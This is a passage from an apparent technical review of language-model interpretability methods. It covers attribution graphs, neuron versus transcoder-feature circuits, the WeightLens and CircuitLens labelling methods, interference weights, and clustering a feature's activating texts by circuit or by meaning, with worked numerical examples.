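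Reading a graph this way is slow. Lindsey and colleagues write that an experienced person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and that testing can take longer. Patel and colleagues, citing the same work, estimate that fully annotating one graph can take one to two researcher-hours.

Much of this time is needed because there are many nodes and each one needs care. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Large dictionaries also tend to split one role among many narrow features. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature active on all twelve, so researchers have to assemble a new "say during" group for each prompt. Labels can be wrong even in simple cases. In graphs for addition, the researchers at first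 mislabeled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed it in the example texts. They sometimes started from automatic labels, but found human ones more reliable.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas prompt is one of the successes. By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. At one to two hours each, annotating them all by hand would take about 7,000 to 14,000 hours.

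## What the graph leaves out, and neurons as an alternative to transcoder features

A program that read attribution graphs automatically would save most of the hours people spend reading them by hand, but its labels would miss whatever the graphs leave out. The graphs leave out anything that the transcoder fails to imitate or that the tracing method holds constant. Some researchers are extending the graphs to cover more of the model. Others build them from the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, which closes only some of the gaps.

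### Gaps in a transcoder graph

In the toy version of the Dallas graph, "Texas" got one of its four units of input from an error node. A label can mention the three units that came from the token "Dallas", but nobody can say what the fourth represents. In their part of *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that in many cases there is so much error that researchers can't trace the important circuits at all. Experiments on the original model can confirm that a labelled path matters, but they won't reveal a path that runs through the errors.

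Each graph also covers only one prompt. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare it to an execution trace, a record of the steps a program took on one input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. They suggest merging the graphs of many related prompts. A graph is also better at explaining why the model gave its answer than why it didn't give another one.

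Addition also shows how the dictionary can shape the explanation. Earlier research found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain "lookup table" features, each for a particular combination of inputs. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen attribute this to the training objective, which encourages a transcoder to preserve information but not geometry. Even if every one of these features had an accurate label, the labels together could miss the model's algorithm.

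A different random starting point can also produce a different dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random initialisation. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one with similar encoder and decoder vectors (cosine similarity above 0.7 for both). With 32,000 features per transcoder, about 9,800 were shared, and these made up 30% of all activations. With a million features, only 22,000 were shared, and these made up 14% of activations. So most labels for the larger dictionary would describe features that a second training run might not find. The threshold is fairly strict, and two dictionaries could divide the same concept in slightly different ways. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every node as part of the original model.

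### Why a head attends to one token and not another

Attribution graphs hold the attention weights constant, so they leave out how those weights were computed. For some tasks, this is the most interesting step. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A standard graph can show that an attention head copied "Mary" to the last token, but not why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John", which is most of the task.

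Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a way to explain attention patterns by the features involved and to add this information to attribution graphs. The idea relies on the form of an attention score. Leaving out a scaling factor and any adjustment for position, the score that a head gives to an earlier token k from the current token q is:

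s = x_qᵀ M x_k

where M combines two of the head's weight matrices. If x_q is a sum of features with activations a_i and directions d_i, and x_k is a sum of features with activations b_j and directions d_j, then:

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ M d_j)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Suppose a "needs a recipient" feature is active on the last token with strength 2, a "person named once" feature is active on "Mary" with strength 3, and the fixed product for the pair is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for "Mary".

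A head turns its scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to 1, so the weight on "Mary" also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. If "Mary" scores 3 and "John" scores 1, "Mary" gets e² (about 7.4) times as much weight as "John". To explain the choice, an analyst needs both the feature pairs that favoured "Mary" and those that favoured "John". With 50 active features on each of two tokens, a single head has 2,500 pairs for those two tokens.

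One way to simplify this is to look for structure in M. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head compares tokens into interpretable, low-dimensional components. The score for two tokens is high when their features align within one of these components.

Another approach is to retrain the model so that its attention is sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this with GPT-2 and uses CLTs to compare attribution graphs before and after. It reports that, on ten pruned graphs from four kinds of task, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. But the simpler graph describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

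A third approach also replaces attention with learned features. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research series, describes "multitoken transcoders", which turn the vector at each earlier token into sparse features and carry those features to later tokens. Each feature is carried using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, so one label can describe information that several heads move together. But because the patterns still come from the original model, this design doesn't explain why the heads attended to those tokens.

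### Circuits made of neurons

A graph built from the model's own MLP neurons doesn't need a transcoder, so nobody has to train one for each new model, and the graph has no transcoder errors. Researchers generally avoided such graphs because they expected neurons to be polysemantic and neuron circuits to be too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuits are too large in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

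Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and a benchmark for subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The benchmark has four sentence templates. For each one, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. They measured m, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one, while fixing every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is:

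(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the result when all units have their average activations. Completeness here uses the same formula after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, so the ideal value is 0. (The completeness score for attribution graphs is a different measure, with an ideal value of 1.) If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with no active circuit, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for the rest, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

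Neurons did well only after two changes to the usual method. One was to use the activations inside an MLP block, before the second matrix mixes them, as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had often used the entries of the block's output vector. With this change, Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute the difference to the block's nonlinear function, which acts on each activation separately and so encourages individual activations to carry meaning. No such function acts on the entries of the output vector.

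The other change was to compute attributions with relevance patching (RelP) instead of integrated gradients, a common choice. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, which took ten backward passes in this experiment, while RelP takes one. RelP replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the current prompt, then multiplies each activation by the gradient of m. Like the method for transcoder graphs, it holds normalisation factors and attention weights constant.

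RelP also needs a rule for the neurons themselves. Each neuron in Llama has two sets of input weights, which produce two numbers, g and u. Its activation is:

a = g · σ(g) · u

where σ(g) is between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate. RelP holds σ(g) constant. If g = 2 and u = 3, then σ(g) is about 0.88 and a is about 5.28. Multiplying g by its gradient gives 5.28, and so does multiplying u by its own, so the two inputs would together get credit for twice the neuron's activation. RelP therefore halves both gradients. Each input gets 2.64, and the total attribution stays the same from one layer to the next.

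With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, much like circuits made of SAE features, but the connections between neurons were less sparse. Starting with the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for anyone to read. The comparison was with SAEs, not transcoders, and used a fairly simple grammatical task.

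Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-trained version of the model. They kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. They labeled these neurons with activation-based descriptions from an earlier project, in which a program had used simulation to pick the best of 20 candidates for each neuron. They manually selected 23 neurons with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

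Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing "Texas", for instance, produced the capitals of other states, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On most of 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

The result shows that the two-step route is visible in neurons, but people did much of the interpretation. The 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their labels made sense. Some labels fit their groups poorly. One neuron in the "Dallas" group is mainly about Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron has a label about words that end in "un". Activation-based labels alone would not have produced these groups. Arora and colleagues say that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and their later system, ADAG,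 groups and labels them automatically. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

### Labelling a neuron by its subcircuits

A neuron may play different roles on different prompts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire try to describe all of a neuron's important roles. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

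One method traces which earlier neurons caused a neuron's activation and which later neurons used it. These connections form a subcircuit. The method then clusters the neuron's subcircuits from different texts into "modes", each corresponding to one computational function. Unlike sorting the texts by topic, this can group texts that look unrelated but involve the same computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Other researchers similarly cluster the activations of transcoder features by circuit.

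Research agents, which are language models that can run experiments, then write descriptions of the neurons. Tigges and colleagues report that a judge model given a neuron's description could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Random texts make this test fairly easy, as with the label "the word 'stop'". The result doesn't show whether the judge could tell Colorado from Utah, or a text that activates the neuron from a similar one that doesn't.

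A harder test measures whether the description captures the activations that affect the model's output. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions. The researchers had a judge predict the neuron's activation on each token from its description, then measured how much of this damage the predicted activations could repair. They repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if ablation raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, a 73% recovery would repair about 0.006. Unlike a correlation, this score gives little weight to activations with no effect on the output. However, it covers only strong activations, so it provides little evidence about what a neuron does the rest of the time.

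Tigges and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems to, because weak activations contribute little to the model's performance. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts on every token, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

### How sparse neurons are

The 92.2% figure covers only the neurons in the chosen experts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of those 4,096 neurons but left untouched a "shared" expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model was using about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would have reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss. The neurons are still sparse by this measure, but less so than the 92.2% figure suggests.

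inneratom-ai also tested 23 models with the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These totals cover everything the model does on a token, and a circuit for one behaviour may need far fewer. Still, they make a complete neuron-level explanation of a large model look difficult.

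The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a major reason to study models' internals is to explain and predict unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A small average rise in loss on ordinary text could hide a much larger rise on rare prompts.

Estimates of how many neurons are polysemantic depend on similar choices. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles because they push the residual stream in opposite directions. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.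 For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on stories about other voyages. Some of its activations seemed unrelated at first because the analysis tool covered only the preceding text, and the next word was often "boat".

A neuron can also look polysemantic from its inputs but have a single effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes "John". Its existing activation-based label doesn't mention the name. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. The share of neurons that are polysemantic could be higher, since a neuron could contribute one concept in one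 text and an unrelated concept in another.

### What learned features add

The best evidence for keeping the dictionary concerns weaker activations and narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a judge could distinguish texts that activate one unit from texts that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but clearly worse when they came from the whole activation range. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in the smallest Gemma 3 model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The neuron's single label scored 0.93, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has only one meaning.

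Transcoders are also much better than neurons at representing particular two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 phrases, then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the features and almost none of the neurons. The figure for neurons was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with human participants whose results favoured learned features over neurons in image models.

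In attribution graphs, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at practical levels of sparsity, but another common type of transcoder, which keeps a fixed number of features per token, did not.

The two kinds of graph overlap in practice. Shabalin and Piotrowski define a "neuron feature" as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. Neuron features made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder they tested except one, which had about 38%. They were less common in early layers. They were the features most likely to reappear after retraining, and they accounted for nearly all of the similarity between the transcoder's and the MLP block's responses to small changes in input.

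Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer, whose activations follow periodic patterns like those of a trigonometric method. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in three transcoders, and ablating those features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So transcoders can contain some of this periodic structure, even if the graph shows it as a collection of separate features.

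The other features are harder to judge. When a prompt asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer activate. The transcoder combines small sets of neurons into cleaner features for the colour, and these would be easier to label. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate a neuron's meanings, but they are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

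## Labelling a feature from its weights and from the circuits that activate it

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use transcoder circuits to label single features in two ways. WeightLens uses the fixed products of decoder and encoder vectors and needs no corpus or explainer model. CircuitLens traces what activated a feature on particular texts.

### WeightLens

WeightLens labels features layer by layer, starting from the first, so that earlier features already have labels when it reaches later ones. It labels each feature in three steps.

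The first step multiplies the model's embedding matrix by the feature's encoder vector. This gives every token a score, which estimates how strongly that token would activate the feature directly. The decoder vector gives the tokens that the feature promotes, as in VocabProj. WeightLens keeps only outliers, the tokens whose z-score (the number of standard deviations from the average) exceeds 4 for GPT-2 or 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would exceed 4.5 by chance.

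In the second step, WeightLens multiplies the decoder vector of every feature in each earlier layer by the current feature's encoder vector. It keeps the features with a z-score above 3 and adds their activating tokens to the list of candidates. This threshold is much looser. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so around 22 features in each earlier layer would pass by chance under a normal distribution.

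The third step removes false candidates. WeightLens runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps the token only if it activates the feature. A standard language tool then merges forms of the same word, such as "prepare" and "preparing", and the remaining words become the label. Adding the promoted tokens is optional, because the single-token test can't check them. In another variant, GPT-4o mini turns both lists into a short description.

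The method assumes that a fixed connection is meaningful only if it is far larger than the others. It also assumes that if the weights strongly support a token and the token reflects what the feature does, the feature should activate on that token in any context, or with no context.

Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B (L20F8684) shows why the second step is necessary. It activates on forms of the word "all", but the tokens with the highest scores in the first step are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The feature has a very strong connection to L18F8684, whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", so L20F8684 can get the right label from the earlier feature. An attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all" supports this. The earlier feature contributed 8.03 to L20F8684, nearly as much as the token "all" contributed directly (8.91).

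The third step, testing the tokens one at a time, is also necessary because it removes unrelated candidates. For example, L21F199 activates mainly on mentions of insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but one of its strongest connections is to a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

This test can also remove correct candidates. L3F9607 activates on Python code that draws graphs with the matplotlib library. It is strongly connected to a feature for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word activates L3F9607 by itself, so WeightLens discards both. The token "receptor" passes the test, and the feature also activates on it in ordinary text. The resulting label is correct about "receptor" but omits the plotting code.

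### How many features WeightLens can label

WeightLens found validated tokens for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. These figures measure how often it produces a label, but the label can be incomplete, as it is for the matplotlib feature.

In Gemma and Llama, coverage is highest in the early layers, falls in the middle and partly recovers near the end, while in GPT-2 it has no such fall. Gemma and Llama represent position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads, which adds further nonlinearity, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference. Gemma's layer 12 is the hardest to label from weights. Only about six of its features are active on an average token, but most of them respond to very specific patterns in context. In layer 21, many of the features that WeightLens can label link a token to a predictable continuation,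 such as "apologize" to "for".

The features that WeightLens can label are also easier for activation-based methods, whose labels score worse on the rest. On the features it can label, WeightLens's labels have FADE scores generally comparable to those of activation-based labels, with higher clarity but lower purity.

WeightLens works only with transcoders. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) presents a similar method for SAE features, also without a corpus or explainer. The method predicts a feature's effect from the feature's direct interactions with the model's components, then checks the prediction by ablating the feature. WeightLens has no equivalent check for the tokens that a feature promotes.

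### Interference weights

The main objection to labelling features from their weights is that a large weight may have no function. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) attributes this to superposition. Features in superposition can't all be perpendicular, so even unrelated features can have nonzero dot products.

The triangle of features from *Toy Models of Superposition* gives a simple example of interference weights, which are connections that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or harm it. If the network just has to pass each feature on unchanged, it needs only the weights of 1 from each feature to itself. The weights of −0.5 between different features are interference weights, which exist only because three features have to share two dimensions.

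In this example, an analyst could remove the interference by ignoring small weights. Olah and colleagues built a harder case, in which a toy network had to fit a more complicated set of connections among 128 features into 16 dimensions. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in real language models. The most direct test is removing a weight to see whether the model's loss rises, but this takes too much computation to do for every pair of features in a large model, which can have tens of millions of features. The researchers describe their results as very preliminary. They also say that avoiding interference was the main reason Anthropic studied attribution graphs for single prompts.

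Ameisen and colleagues had proposed a cheaper correction in 2025, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). It multiplies the fixed weight V between a source feature s and a target feature t by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

TWERA = V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. Take four tokens and two possible sources for one target, with invented numbers:

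| | V | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | – |
| Source A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.25 |

Source A has the larger weight but is never active at the same time as the target, so its TWERA is 0. For source B, the fraction is (3×2 + 5×6) / (2 + 6) = 4.5, so its TWERA is 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25.

When Ameisen and colleagues used TWERA to re-rank the connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many unrelated features dropped out. But TWERA can also give a high rank to a connection with a tiny fixed weight, so it does more than remove interference. It also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that always switches the target off is never active at the same time as the target and scores 0. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that TWERA makes the result depend on the sample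 of text, which WeightLens is meant to avoid. They use the outlier thresholds and the single-token test instead.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) measured interference in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder and wrote out the weight between every pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs that can interact, about 331 million weights in total.

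In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a weight is removed, and it is negative for a harmful weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, it is:

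effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² p(1 − p)]

A large weight can have little effect if other parts of the model make its output token very unlikely. For example, if s is 1, a weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008, while a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.42, about 500 times as much. In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness put "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

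The largest weights were helpful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, where they promoted the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights promoted tokens in Arabic script. Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead worked far less well. The remaining network was still complex. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, or roughly 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues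 conclude that better features are more likely to help than a better way of filtering weights.

These results come from a tiny model, and nobody has made the same measurements for the models that WeightLens labels. The results still suggest which parts of a WeightLens label to trust. The single-token test will usually remove an unrelated token that interference puts on the list of candidates, but it can't restore a relevant token whose weight was too small to make the list. The test also doesn't apply to promoted tokens, so it can't check connections like the weight from "IN" to "utions".

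Another feature in the one-layer model activates on line breaks in blocks of code, but its weight from the line-break token is small. Most of the input that activates it comes through attention, from earlier tokens such as "public". Large negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from activating on those. A method that looks for large positive weights and then tests single tokens could miss the line-break token, and would probably find no label for this feature.

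### Tracing what activated a feature

CircuitLens is intended for features that depend on context. Like the standard pipeline, it needs a corpus and an explainer, but it changes which texts go to the explainer and how much of each text is included.

CircuitLens first samples 100 texts for each feature from the full range of activations. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so a simple random sample would contain few strong ones. CircuitLens therefore divides the activations into 20 bands and weights each activation by 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of activations in its band. If one band has 10,000 activations and another has 10, a simple random sample would draw from the first 1,000 times as often as from the second, while the weighted sample draws from it only about twice as often.

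For each text, CircuitLens then calculates how much every earlier token contributed to the feature through each attention head. If the head gives token k an attention weight of α, the contribution is:

α · (e · W x_k)

where x_k is the token's vector, W is the head's fixed matrix and e is the feature's encoder vector. Take the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't". In "Please don't stop", suppose that a head gives "don't" an attention weight of 0.6 and "Please" a weight of 0.1, and that the products in brackets are 5 and 2. The contributions are then 3 and 0.2. CircuitLens keeps the outliers, which here would leave "don't", along with the token on which the feature is active. It masks the rest of the text.

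The explainer receives fragments such as "allows us to" and "purpose [...] is to", with the most strongly activating token marked. It is prompted to look for repeated words, punctuation and grammatical patterns before meaning, and to answer "No concept found" if nothing recurs. Working from fragments makes the explainer's task easier, but the label then depends on the trace being right. By the middle layers, a token's vector also contains information from earlier tokens, so the token that CircuitLens keeps may not be where the information originated.

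Feature L12F619 is hard to interpret from its activations alone because it activates on many kinds of people and things, with no obvious theme. The traces show that the text has either already mentioned each one or marks it with a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". The feature seems to track references to something already introduced, such as the second "van" in "A van hit a car, and the van drove off". An explainer given only the activations would have to work this out from the surrounding text.

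CircuitLens can also trace a feature's effect on the model's output. The model continues each text for up to 15 tokens. CircuitLens calculates the feature's contribution to the logit of each new token, then marks the tokens that the feature influenced. Neuronpedia's "say X" labels, by contrast, use the words that came next in the corpus. The CircuitLens measure is closer to a causal effect, but it is still an attribution and doesn't test what happens when the feature is changed.

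The effect of L21F91 on the model's output is more informative than the tokens that activate it. The feature activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs in scientific prose. After "shall be conducted on", the model continued with "the basis of the results", and the feature contributed to "the basis". After a sentence ending in "is proposed", the model began the next with "The mechanism is based on", and the feature contributed to "based on". A label written only from the activating tokens would probably describe a preposition and some verbs, and miss the feature's main effect, which is to produce phrases such as "based on" and "on the basis of", sometimes several tokens after it activates.

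Features in early layers rarely contributed directly to the generated tokens. Those in later layers did so more often, and most of their influence was on the first new token.

### Grouping texts by their circuits

A feature may activate for several different reasons, and a single set of 100 texts would mix them together. CircuitLens therefore groups the texts by what contributed to the activation. For each text, it lists the earlier features that made a significant contribution, along with the attention heads that did so and how far back each head's source token was. It drops contributors that appear in too few of the texts, then compares every pair of lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either:

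J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose that a feature activates on the word "bank", and that four of its texts have these contributors:

| Text | Contributors |
|---|---|
| A | money, loans, head 3 from two tokens back |
| B | money, loans, interest |
| C | money, loans, deposits |
| D | rivers, water, head 3 from two tokens back |

Texts A and B share two of the four contributors that appear in either, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. Text D shares only the attention head with A, so their similarity is 1/5 = 0.2. It shares no contributors with B or C, so its similarity to each is 0.

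The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then joins texts that have enough close neighbours and leaves the rest as outliers. (The paper's appendix names a variant, HDBSCAN.) The distance between two texts is one minus their similarity. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report a maximum distance of 0.7 and a minimum of three texts. With these settings, plain DBSCAN would put A, B and C in one cluster and leave D out. With a maximum distance of 0.8, D would join them because it shares a head with A.

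The explainer writes a label of under 20 words for each cluster, then combines these labels into one sentence of under 30 words. It can also add tokens from WeightLens at this stage. Anyone can still check the final label against the separate clusters and their circuits.

L21F612 shows how this helps with a feature that has several uses. In one cluster of texts, about anatomy, it often activates on common words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the", and an explainer could learn very little from them. The output trace shows that it promotes names of body parts, such as "knee", which the model produced after "flexion in". The contributors to this cluster include features for limbs, joints and bone disease. A second cluster has features for dashes and hyphenated expressions, and a third has features for medicine, abbreviations and the "@" sign. A label written from the strongest activations would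 probably describe only the most common of these uses.

The clusters can also be too narrow. Another feature activates on colours, mostly of clothing. With a maximum distance of 0.7, CircuitLens found one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black boxes and bags. It left out texts about white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock. With a maximum of 0.8, all of these texts formed one cluster, which gives a better description of the feature. Their circuits all share features for colours and materials, so the smaller clusters are subdivisions of one meaning.

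Some contributors could instead make unrelated texts look alike. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found three features, in layers 6 to 8, that appear in the circuits of most texts for both L21F612 and the colour feature. They are active on many inputs and hard to interpret, and may partly compensate for the transcoder's errors. Adding three shared contributors to texts B and D would raise their similarity from 0 to 3/9, or 0.33. Their distance would then be 0.67, close enough for them to count as neighbours. The frequency filter doesn't prevent this, because it removes only rare contributors.

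The average number of clusters per feature in Gemma 2 2B varied by layer:

| Layer | Clusters per feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 2.95 |

The figure for layer 0 is low partly because the method uses earlier features to tell texts apart, and layer 0 has none. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take the high figure for layer 7 as a sign of clear polysemanticity. This interpretation calls for caution, because the same settings would split the colour feature into at least two clusters. Layer 12 had the largest share of features for which every text was an outlier, so its average does not show that the method found no groups for many of its features.

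### Grouping texts by meaning instead

Other methods also write several labels for one feature or neuron, but they group the evidence by meaning and don't use circuits. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations. A separate model converts each text into a vector that represents its meaning, and k-means sorts the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating texts. There are always five labels, so PRISM measures polysemanticity by how much they differ. OpenAI's 2023 project had described one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

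Kopf and colleagues score a label much as FADE measures clarity, by the chance that a text written about the concept activates the feature more than an ordinary text does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. But PRISM has five chances to produce a good label, and the best of five still scored 0.65 when the labels belonged to other neurons. The average PRISM label also scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's. The result suggests that a typical neuron gets at least one good label from PRISM, but it doesn't show that all five are better than a single label. For SAE features, even the best of the five scored no higher than labels from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output-centric method.

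*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups parts of a draft label instead of texts. One language model writes a broad description of a neuron from its strongest activations, and another splits that description into single conditions. NeuronScope groups conditions with similar meanings, then rewrites a description for each group over about five rounds, using scores from previous rounds as feedback. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. However, if the first draft misses something that activates the neuron, no group represents it, and later rounds are unlikely to recover it.

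NeuronScope found between 2.2 and 2.5 meanings per neuron in the four layers of Gemma 2 2B it tested, and between 4.5 and 5.5 in Llama 3.1 8B. CircuitLens found more clusters than this for transcoder features in Gemma's layer 7, although researchers train transcoders to produce units with fewer meanings than neurons. The most likely explanation is that the two methods count different things. Texts with the same meaning can activate a feature through several circuits, which CircuitLens counts separately.

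*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) describes a method between the two approaches. It takes the vector that enters the MLP block at each text's activating token, multiplies each entry by the neuron's corresponding input weight, and clusters the results. Suppose the input weights are (2, 0, 1). Inputs of (3, 5, 0) and (3, −5, 0) both become (6, 0, 0), because they differ only in the entry whose weight is zero. An input of (0, 5, 6) becomes (0, 0, 6), so it goes in a different group even though it activates the neuron just as strongly. The method can separate texts by the information that the neuron uses, but it doesn't show which earlier features or tokens supplied that information.

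The choice between grouping texts by meaning and grouping them by circuit matters most when meaning and mechanism differ. L12F619 activates on references to things already mentioned, which can occur in texts on any subject. Grouping by meaning would tend to separate these texts by topic, and could produce labels that describe the topics but miss what the texts have in common. For L21F612, grouping by meaning might instead combine two clusters of medical texts, one with circuits for body parts and the other with circuits for abbreviations. Goodfire's modes for neurons also rely on the distinction between meaning and mechanism.

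These examples support grouping by circuit, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Their baselines write one label per feature without clustering, so their method's higher scores could come from the masking, the sampling or the clustering. A direct test would apply both kinds of clustering to the same features, with the same explainer, and compare the labels.

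## Grouping the features of a graph by their responses to test prompts

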